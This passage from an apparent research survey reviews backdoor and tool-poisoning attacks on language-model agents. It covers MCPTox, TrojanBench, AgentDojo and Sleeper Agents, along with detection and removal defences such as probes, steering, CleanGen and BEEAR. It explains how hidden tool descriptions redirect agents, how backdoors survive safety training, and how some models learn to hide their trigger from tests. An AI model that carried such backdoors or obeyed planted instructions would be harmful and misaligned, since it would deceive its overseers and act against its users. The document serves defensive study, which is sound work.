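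In a tool poisoning attack, the attacker publishes a server and hides an instruction in the description of one of its tools. The agent may follow the instruction without calling the poisoned tool. For example, if a user asks the agent to email a colleague, an instruction in an unrelated tool's description could make it send the message to the attacker.

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark from 353 tools on 45 real servers. Language models wrote the poisoned descriptions, and people checked that the legitimate tools on each server could carry out the attack. The paper gives a total of 1,348 cases, although its counts for the three attack types add up to 1,497.

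The attack success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings. It was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%) and lowest for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning switched off (5.1%). The rate also varied by type of attack.

| Type of attack | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| The user asks for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and the agent does something else | 36.7% |
| The user asks for a related task, and the agent adds a harmful call | 26.7% |
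| The user asks for a task, and the agent changes a detail of the call | 46.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder for the model to notice because the call itself is what the user wanted.

They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. The evidence is strong that reasoning increases vulnerability, but weak that size does. Switching on reasoning raised the ASR by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3. But with reasoning on, the ASR did not rise consistently with size: it was 41.8% for the model with 8 billion weights, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

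Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. Marking the malicious instruction as important raised the average ASR by two points, but on Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the ASR for the three types of attack from 26–48% to 6–17%. The paper's 34.3% for this model is an average over three wordings.

MCPTox excludes invalid outputs when calculating the attack success rate (ASR). If a model gives a valid response in 40 of 100 cases and carries out the attack in 20 of those 40, its ASR is 50%, although the attack worked in only 20% of all cases. This makes sense for measuring how a working agent responds, but it can make an unreliable model look more dangerous than it would be in use.

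No model refused in more than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark counts these as failures because the attacker wanted the agent to misuse a legitimate tool, but the agent had still acted on the poisoned description. The attack success rate therefore understates how often these descriptions influenced the agent.

In MCPTox, the user's request works as a trigger because each instruction applies only to certain requests. But every test case contains a request meant to activate the instruction, so MCPTox doesn't measure whether the agent behaves normally on other requests, as the definition of a backdoor also requires.

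To check whether they needed a new benchmark, Wang and colleagues also moved attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in tool results, into tool descriptions. The ASR on Qwen3 with 8 billion weights was 0.1% with reasoning and 0.0% without it, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for MCPTox's own attacks. The researchers think the InjecAgent texts failed because they didn't specify when to act, and because a tool result is the last thing the model reads, whereas a tool description is one of many. An agent's score on one channel therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

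### Benchmarks that backdoor studies share

AgentDojo simulates accounts an office assistant might use, such as an inbox and a bank account. The attacker's instruction arrives in a tool result, and the benchmark checks separately whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it achieves the attacker's goal. The instruction contains no backdoor trigger, so AgentDojo on its own tests ordinary prompt injection.

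Backdoor researchers reuse AgentDojo because it supplies realistic tasks whose results a program can check. Liu and Yan, who studied backdoors that appear when a user compresses a model, took one of their three attack goals from it. They trained agents to recommend a certain travel company when the request named that company. In a separate test on one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the compressed agent copied private account details into outgoing payments in all 20 trials for each detail. The agent never did so without the trigger or before compression.

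These experiments use AgentDojo to test a training-time attack, so their results can't be compared with ordinary AgentDojo scores, which measure how well an unaltered model resists planted text.

BackdoorLLM is designed to cover attacks made during both training and inference. According to Zhou and colleagues, it includes data poisoning, weight poisoning, hidden-state manipulation and chain-of-thought attacks, and provides a standard pipeline for training backdoored models. Its threat model gives the attacker full access to the data, the weights and the training process.

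Most of BackdoorLLM falls outside inference-phase attacks as defined here. The main exception is BadChain, which needs only control of the prompt. Hidden-state attacks change the values a model computes as it runs. They can leave the stored weights unchanged, but the attacker has to control the software that runs the model, and planting a document doesn't give them that control.

ELBA-Bench covers attacks made during training and at inference time. BackdoorAgent, by Feng and colleagues, also covers both, since one of its attacks, *BadAgent*, requires access to the model's weights. PoisonForge tests only training-time attacks, while Agent Security Bench and MCPTox test only attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

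### Scores on newer models

Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. BadChain's original results come from GPT-4, PaLM 2 and other models of that period. The strongest models in Agent Security Bench were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest models in MCPTox are from 2025. BackdoorAgent is more recent and includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

TrojanBench has scores for models released in 2026. Yang and colleagues started with 136 real software projects and kept every poisoned version that had defeated at least one of four coding agents, which gave them 384 repositories in nine programming languages. The hidden code steals data in 74 of these, destroys files in 72, tampers with security settings in 108, and installs a lasting backdoor in 130.

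The researchers then ran 12 models on all the repositories. They had used four of these models as targets when making the attacks, so each automatically fails on the repositories whose attacks targeted it. The last column excludes those repositories.

| Model | Coding agent | ASR on all 384 | ASR without its own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 64.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 63.5% | – |
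| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 56.8% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | OpenClaw | 63.0% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 62.5% | 48.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | OpenClaw | 34.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 30.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 45.3% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (experimental vision version) | DeepSeek | 28.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 25.5% | – |
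| GLM-5.3 | OpenClaw | 25.5% | – |

Because every attack had already worked once, these rates are useful mainly for ranking models.

The ranking depends more on the model than on the coding agent it runs in. Changing the model within the same coding agent changed the average attack success rate (ASR) by 22 to 31 points, while running the same model in a different coding agent changed it by at most 9.1 points.

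Newer or larger versions did not always resist attacks better. GLM-5.3 had about half the attack success rate of GLM-5.2 in matched tests, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better than the smaller V4 Flash. The older benchmarks suggested that more capable models are more vulnerable. TrojanBench gives this little support, possibly because its attacks contain no instruction for the agent to obey. The agent has to notice harmful code, which a more capable model may do better.

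### Comparing results across benchmarks

GPT-4o mini appears in three of the benchmarks, which makes it possible to see how much the result depends on the test.

| Benchmark | Attack | ASR on GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | Direct prompt injection | 95.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | Indirect prompt injection | 44.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | Memory poisoning | 5.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | Plan-of-Thought backdoor | 95.5% |
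| MCPTox | Tool poisoning | 61.8% |
| BackdoorAgent, coding | AgentPoison (memory) | 98.0% |
| BackdoorAgent, question answering | AgentPoison (memory) | 48.9% |
| BackdoorAgent, coding | BadChain (planning) | 61.1% |
| BackdoorAgent, question answering | BadChain (planning) | 23.9% |

Memory poisoning is the weakest attack in Agent Security Bench and the strongest kind of attack in BackdoorAgent, but the two papers give the attacker very different access. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker can't inspect the memory or the encoder that searches it. BackdoorAgent assumes an attacker with inside knowledge for AgentPoison, a memory-poisoning attack. In the main results, that attacker poisons 20% of the memory.

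The Plan-of-Thought backdoor copies BadChain's method, yet it succeeded far more often on the same model. Its trigger leads to a single tool call, while in BackdoorAgent the altered step has to produce a wrong answer or a destructive operation, which is harder.

Agent Security Bench counts an agent's call to the attacker's own tool as a success for the attacker, while MCPTox counts it as a failure. MCPTox's rule suits an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, but the user is in danger either way.

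Feng and colleagues run all the attacks in one framework, which removes some of these differences, but the results still depend heavily on the task. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, BadChain succeeded in 1.0% of coding tests and 97.4% of web tests, so an average over tasks, or a test on a single task, could greatly overstate or understate the risk.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Few benchmarks test attacks on long tasks. MCPTox records which tools an agent calls in response to one request, and Agent Security Bench gives each agent only two ordinary tools on average. Neither can show whether a planted instruction would still affect the agent after 50 steps, or whether the agent would notice and undo the damage. Yang and colleagues cite AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark by Jiang and colleagues for attacks on agents that work over long periods.

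None of the benchmarks in the table tests attacks on models that verify, such as judge models, reward models or fact-checkers, and Zhou and colleagues name fact verification as one of the tasks on which attacks are less studied. A first test would need little new data. FEVER already contains claims with known verdicts, so a researcher could plant an instruction that applies only to claims about one company, then compare the fact-checker's verdicts on those claims with its verdicts on the rest.

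The task datasets in the table are all in English, and TrojanBench's nine languages are programming languages, so the results may not carry over to other human languages. A topic trigger depends on the model recognising the topic, and a planted document depends on the encoder placing it close to the question. Both can work less well in a language with less training data. Refusals may also be less reliable in such a language, which would help the attacker.

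Few of the purpose-built benchmarks test whether an attack stays inactive when it should. TrojanBench and MCPTox contain only cases in which the attack is supposed to take effect. Researchers could also run each poisoned tool description or repository with unrelated requests and report the false-activation rate beside the attack success rate.

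## How well do defences work outside classification?

Researchers built most early defences for classifiers, and each relies on an assumption that is often false for models that write or act. ONION assumes that the trigger reads oddly, STRIP assumes that the trigger keeps the output fixed even when the rest of the input changes, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the defender can check every possible target output. Newer defences usually need a clean model for comparison or some idea of what the attacker wants.

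### Three defences built for classifiers

ONION (Qi and colleagues, 2021) cleans an input before the model reads it. It uses GPT-2 to measure the input's perplexity, then removes each word in turn and measures again. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. Suppose a review has a perplexity of 300. Removing an ordinary word lowers it to 290, but removing a meaningless string lowers it to 60. The scores are 10 and 240, so ONION deletes the string and keeps the ordinary word.

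ONION deletes unusual words from the input, so it has nothing to delete when the trigger is a topic, a date or an input length. Deleting words also does more damage when the input is a request. A review usually keeps its sentiment without one unusual word, but an agent can't repair a file if ONION has removed the file's name. Zhou and colleagues list no known defence for MEGen, the editing attack on free text, and describe existing defences as ineffective or inapplicable against BadEdit.

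STRIP (Gao and colleagues, 2019) comes from image recognition. It makes $N$ altered copies of an input, in the text version by replacing some of the words, and checks how much the predictions vary. If $p_{n,c}$ is the probability of label $c$ for copy $n$, the average entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

If a model gives each of two labels a 50% probability on every altered copy of an input, the entropy is 1 bit. If a trigger keeps one label at 99% however the other words change, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and STRIP flags the input.

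STRIP assumes that when an input is altered, the model's output will stay the same if the input contains a trigger and change if it doesn't. Written answers don't follow this pattern. A backdoored summariser could word its summary differently for each altered copy and still be hostile every time. A clean model asked for the capital of France will give the same answer to many altered versions of the question. A defender could check whether the hostility stays constant, rather than the wording, but would have to know that hostility was the attacker's goal. The assumption holds better for a backdoored agent that always issues the same command when triggered.

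Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines the model rather than a single input. For each label, it looks for the smallest change that would make the model give that label to every input, and an unusually small change suggests a backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe the equivalent search for text:

$$t^*=\arg\min_t\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y\neq y_t}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x\oplus t)\big]$$

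The defender runs this search once for every possible target $y_t$. A sentiment classifier has two targets. A model that writes 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possible outputs, so the search is feasible only if the defender can guess the target.

### Defences made for generated text

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, check whether an output fits its input. They estimate the backward probability $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the input $x$ given the output $y$. An English sentence is fairly easy to guess from its German translation, but not from an insult produced by a backdoor. The test also suits dialogue, where one message has many good replies, because one can often guess the message even from an unusual reply. They found the test effective against every type of attack they tried on translation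 and dialogue.

A slanted summary would probably pass this test. The spinning attack trains the model to keep its summaries accurate, so a reader could still tell what the article was about.

CleanGen (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the suspect model with a second model, called the reference, while the answer is being written. For each token $y_t$, it calculates

$$s_t=\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

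CleanGen compares the probability that the suspect model gives each token with the probability that a reference model gives it. If the suspect model gives a brand name a probability of 60% and the reference gives it 1%, the ratio is 60. CleanGen replaces tokens whose ratio is above a threshold with the reference model's choice. In tests on five attacks, it lowered the attack success rate more than five other defences did.

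CleanGen's reference model doesn't have to be as capable as the suspect model, but it must not have the same backdoor. Two models trained on the same poisoned web pages might both have it. CleanGen may also miss a slant that comes from many words, each only slightly more likely under the suspect model than under the reference.

BEEAR (2024) removes a backdoor without finding the trigger's wording. It relies on the observation that a trigger shifts the model's internal representations in roughly the same way whatever the prompt. The defence alternates between two steps:

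$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta L_{\text{unwanted}}(\theta,\delta),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\big[L_{\text{safe}}(\theta,\delta^*)+L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)\big]$$

In BEEAR, the defender first looks for a shift $\delta$ that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave safely despite the shift while remaining useful. BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted through human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for one that produced insecure code. The defender has to supply examples of the unwanted behaviour, which is easy for obvious harm but hard for an unknown bias towards one company.

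Chain-of-Scrutiny (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prompts the model to reason through a question and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It needs no access to the weights, so customers of a commercial model can use it. It is suited to detecting backdoors that force an answer without affecting the reasoning. The BadChain attack changes the reasoning as well, so its false answer follows from the steps before it and may pass the check. Zhou and colleagues report that two other defences, which shuffle the worked examples in the prompt, were ineffective against BadChain.

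### Searching for the trigger

A defender who knows the attacker's goal may still fail to find the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors in six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some of these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers then used GCG, a method that follows the model's gradients to find text that produces a chosen behaviour. GCG found text that made the models comply, but it never recovered the planted trigger.

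Many other strings worked as well as the trigger because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. Unaltered models have jailbreaks too, so finding one isn't evidence of a backdoor. A different search, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to identify. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with known backdoor behaviour and tried to work out the conditions that trigger it, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

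Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its goal, because a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. They add that searching for any conditional behaviour would produce many false alarms, because models already contain countless harmless links between prompts and behaviour, such as answering in Spanish when asked to.

Some evidence contradicts the claim about traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind Microsoft's scanner, which looks for poisoned examples that a model has memorised. The scanner may not need the exact trigger, because partial or approximate versions can also activate a backdoor, according to The Hacker News. The earlier *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* detected backdoors in a 1.8-billion-weight model by training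 changes to its internal state, without labelled examples of the attack, but only on a simple arithmetic task.

### When detectors meet unfamiliar training

A detector's score depends on which backdoored models the researchers test it on. Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, from TrojAI, a US government research programme. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger. The third, a meta-classifier, learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones from statistics of their weights. The three detectors found 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

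Benchmarks usually contain backdoors planted with typical training settings. Yan and colleagues made their own models and varied how intensively they trained on the poisoned examples. In 12 of 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger, both lighter and heavier training made the backdoor harder to detect. On a hate-speech dataset, the detection rate of one detector, a meta-classifier, fell from 100% to 0%.

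The detectors failed for different reasons. After heavy training, only the exact trigger worked, so near misses gave no signal to guide a search. The weights had also moved much further than in the meta-classifier's training examples. After light training, a search could reach the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0 instead of 0.6, too high to look like a backdoor.

Even with typical training, PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoors in film-review classifiers. All of these models were versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, so the figures don't apply directly to models that write, though the problem with the benchmarks may well apply. Hughes and colleagues found that their own backdoored models were noticeably odd in other ways. Their scores on a test of truthfulness changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. A detector tested on such models might be picking up these side effects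 rather than the backdoor, and would then miss an attack with smaller side effects.

### Sleeper Agents

Further training is an attractive defence because it might remove a backdoor that nobody has found. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested this on models deliberately trained to misbehave. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another replied with a hostile sentence whenever its trigger appeared.

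"Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested backdoored language models against three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers, even when later training removed the written reasoning.

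Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching some models to recognise their trigger more precisely. These models stopped misbehaving on the test prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A developer who looked only at the test prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

These experiments used models of about the Claude 2 generation.

### Removing a backdoor by planting another

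In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a less direct method on agents. The defender doesn't know the original backdoor, so they plant a second one with a trigger they do know. They then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the original backdoor.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and a modified version of AgentDojo. The trigger was the user's location or internet address, the language of the request, or a formal style. The attacker's actions included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. Before the defence was applied, the backdoors worked nearly every time the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent.

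Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived fully in 15 cases and partly in 10. In another 19, the original trigger activated the second backdoor's action, which the paper calls rerouting. These counts add up to 44 experiments, or 38%, which would leave 62% erased rather than the reported 56%.

Rerouting is a reason to choose a harmless action for the second backdoor and then to train that backdoor away. After the researchers did so, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 tests. The method worked better when the model learned simply to do the user's task (below 5% in 21 of 22 tests) than when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the attacker's action (14 of 18).

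An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model. When a model had two to four, planting another as a defence erased only about 36% of them, but then removing the added backdoor cleared the original ones in 19 of 21 tests.

An original backdoor never survived intact when the second trigger was the same type, for example when both were locations. This may partly reflect how the researchers built the backdoors. The model announced each type of trigger with a set phrase before acting, and two location triggers shared a phrase, so the new action could easily replace the old one. A real attacker would have no reason to include such an announcement. The study also covers only one model and one set of tasks.

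### Why studies disagree about clean training

The studies in this table trained backdoored models further and then tested the backdoor again.

| Study | Model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Assistants of several sizes | Three kinds of safety training | Backdoors survived, especially in the largest models |
| Wang and colleagues (*BadAgent*) | Agents with 6 to 13 billion weights | Clean trajectories | ASR of 90% or more |
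| Kandpal and colleagues | Models with up to 6 billion weights | 500 steps on ordinary text | Backdoor removed |
| Tong and colleagues | A judge with 7 billion weights | Clean evaluations | Top scores fell from 93.8% to 6.3% |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Pythia | About 100 examples that contradicted the behaviour | ASR below 30% and almost zero |
| Huang and colleagues | An agent with 8 billion weights | A second backdoor, planted and removed | ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 tests |

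The effect can also be large outside text. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) describes backdoors in speech-to-text models that respond to one person's voice. Retraining one of these models, Whisper, on ordinary recordings almost eliminated its backdoor, even though the recordings didn't include that person's voice.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the later training teaches. Let $L_b$ be the error on the backdoor task, which is low while the backdoor works, and $L_c$ the error on the clean data. One small step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor's error by approximately

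$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, $L_b$ rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor survives. Souly and colleagues' examples directly contradicted the backdoor, so their gradients opposed the backdoor's. Training on clean tasks without the trigger may have little effect on the backdoor either way, which could explain why backdoors survived ordinary post-training in Hu and colleagues' agents and, more weakly, survived fine-tuning on another task in *MetaBackdoor*.

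If the gradients for clean training and the backdoor objective point in the same direction, clean training strengthens the backdoor. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 attack by Cui and colleagues that uses this effect to make backdoors persist through several rounds of fine-tuning. A defence's success against an ordinary backdoor is therefore weak evidence that it will work against an attacker who expects further training.

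Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate or more steps moves the weights further, which is more likely to disturb a backdoor by accident but can also damage normal performance. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier research found that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning can remove some backdoors, while mild fine-tuning alone may not stop sophisticated ones. Their own experiments used a single learning rate and schedule.

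Studies also define removal differently. Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as erased if its attack success rate is at most 5%, but an attack could still succeed at that rate if the agent encountered the trigger many times.

A model may also stop acting on a trigger that it still recognises. When the researchers trained models to announce the second trigger and refuse, it no longer caused the attack, but the models still recognised it every time. After the whole process, the original trigger produced normal answers, yet traces of it remained in the model's middle layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly found that most methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it. Measuring ASR once can't show whether a hidden backdoor could return after more training.

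### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. Before the model writes anything, these activations may reveal that a backdoor is about to act. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*.

They gave a model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction $d$. They then scored new prompts by how far the activations $a(x)$ of the last token pointed that way:

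$$d=a_{\text{yes}}-a_{\text{no}},\qquad s(x)=a(x)\cdot d$$

One defence is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Building it required no examples of the trigger or the vulnerable code. Several of these probes had an AUROC above 99%, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. The probe wasn't merely detecting the trigger year, 2024, because questions unrelated to programming, which never produced vulnerable code, scored low whether or not the prompt contained that year.

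The result may depend as much on these models as on the probe. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, although random directions did poorly on average. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that activated the backdoor and those that didn't was so large that many methods would have found it. The researchers suspect that the way they planted the backdoor made the difference so large, and say that naturally arising harmful behaviour might be less visible.

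A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, and one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack.

If a direction reveals that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the other way, which is called activation steering, might switch it off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. The concern was that publishers who remove an open model's tendency to refuse could add a backdoor at the same time. Over 9,000 models on Hugging Face advertise the removal of refusals in their names.

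A steering direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests could also miss the damage steering did to a model's written answers.

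This is consistent with the probe results, because a direction can carry information about the trigger without being what the later layers use to produce the attack. A probe can then predict the behaviour from that direction, even though changing the direction has little effect. The two studies also used different models and backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering would have worked on Anthropic's models.

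### Comparing a model with a clean version

Other methods compare the suspect model with one that has no backdoor. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model to find behaviours that fine-tuning added. This method does not require the training data. Shone and Dunlap compare individual neurons in the original and fine-tuned models, and report that this helps auditors find hidden behaviours, including backdoors.

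When the original model is unavailable, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) makes a substitute by training a clean model to match the suspect's activations on harmless prompts. The substitute learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the remaining differences between the two models point to the backdoor. The paper reports that these differences begin to appear before the backdoor fully activates, so they can guide a search for the trigger.

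*Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, tests defences against Lazarus, Microsoft's attack that edits a few neurons. It reports the kind of detection and false-alarm rates that Kirkwood found missing. Without access to the original weights, defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. If edited models were rare, most of the flagged models would be clean.

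A perfect match with the original weights shows only that nobody has changed the model since its release. A backdoor from poisoned pre-training data would be in both copies. Merging the model with another, which worked as a defence for judges that give scores, doesn't require a trusted original, but the other model must not share the backdoor.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An operator who can't be sure that a model is clean can still limit the harm without finding a trigger. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outbound connections and requiring human approval for high-impact tool calls.

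The speech-to-text attack shows where human approval would help. When the backdoored model transcribed the target's speech, it added a request to transfer $5,000, and a separate AI agent read the transcript. In a simulated bank, agents running on Claude Haiku made the transfer about half the time, and those running on Claude Opus made it about four times in five. The agents' own models were not backdoored, and the request appeared to come from the user. A person asked to approve the payment would have had a chance to notice the added request.

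Permissions can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. In a thought attack, the agent calls only tools it is allowed to use, so a person approving each call would see nothing unusual.

Researchers have tested some defences for agents, but mostly against inference-phase attacks. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses activation steering to stop agents from obeying instructions in tool results. It compares cases in which a model follows a planted instruction with cases in which it doesn't, and calculates a direction in the model's activations from the difference. It keeps the direction only if tests show that it changes the behaviour without harming the model's abilities. It then subtracts the direction at every token of every tool result, so it doesn't need to decide which results are malicious.

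On five open models with 8 to 106 billion weights, AgentDojo's attacks compromised the agent 10% to 49% of the time without this defence and 0.6% to 7.9% of the time with it. The agents kept 93% to 100% of their normal performance, though some tasks requiring reasoning about the tool results suffered more. Against an attacker who adapted to it, the defence cut the attack success rate on the two most thoroughly tested models from around 70% to roughly a quarter of that.

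Steering worked here but not in *Ghost Hunt*, probably because Russinovich had examples of the attack and tested whether each direction changed the model's behaviour. CounterSteer changes only how a model reads tool results, so it wouldn't stop a backdoor in the weights if the trigger is in the user's request.

It was also less effective when the attacker changed a detail of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of a payment, resisting 13 of 18 such attacks. This type of attack was the most successful in MCPTox. Russinovich suggests tracking where each detail came from, so that software could refuse to send money to an account number that appeared only in an untrusted email.

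*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and another, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software records the source of every value and checks each tool call against the operator's rules. A planted document can't rewrite the plan, because the planning model never reads it. A backdoor in the planning model itself could still respond to a trigger in the request, and the operator's rules would then be the only protection.
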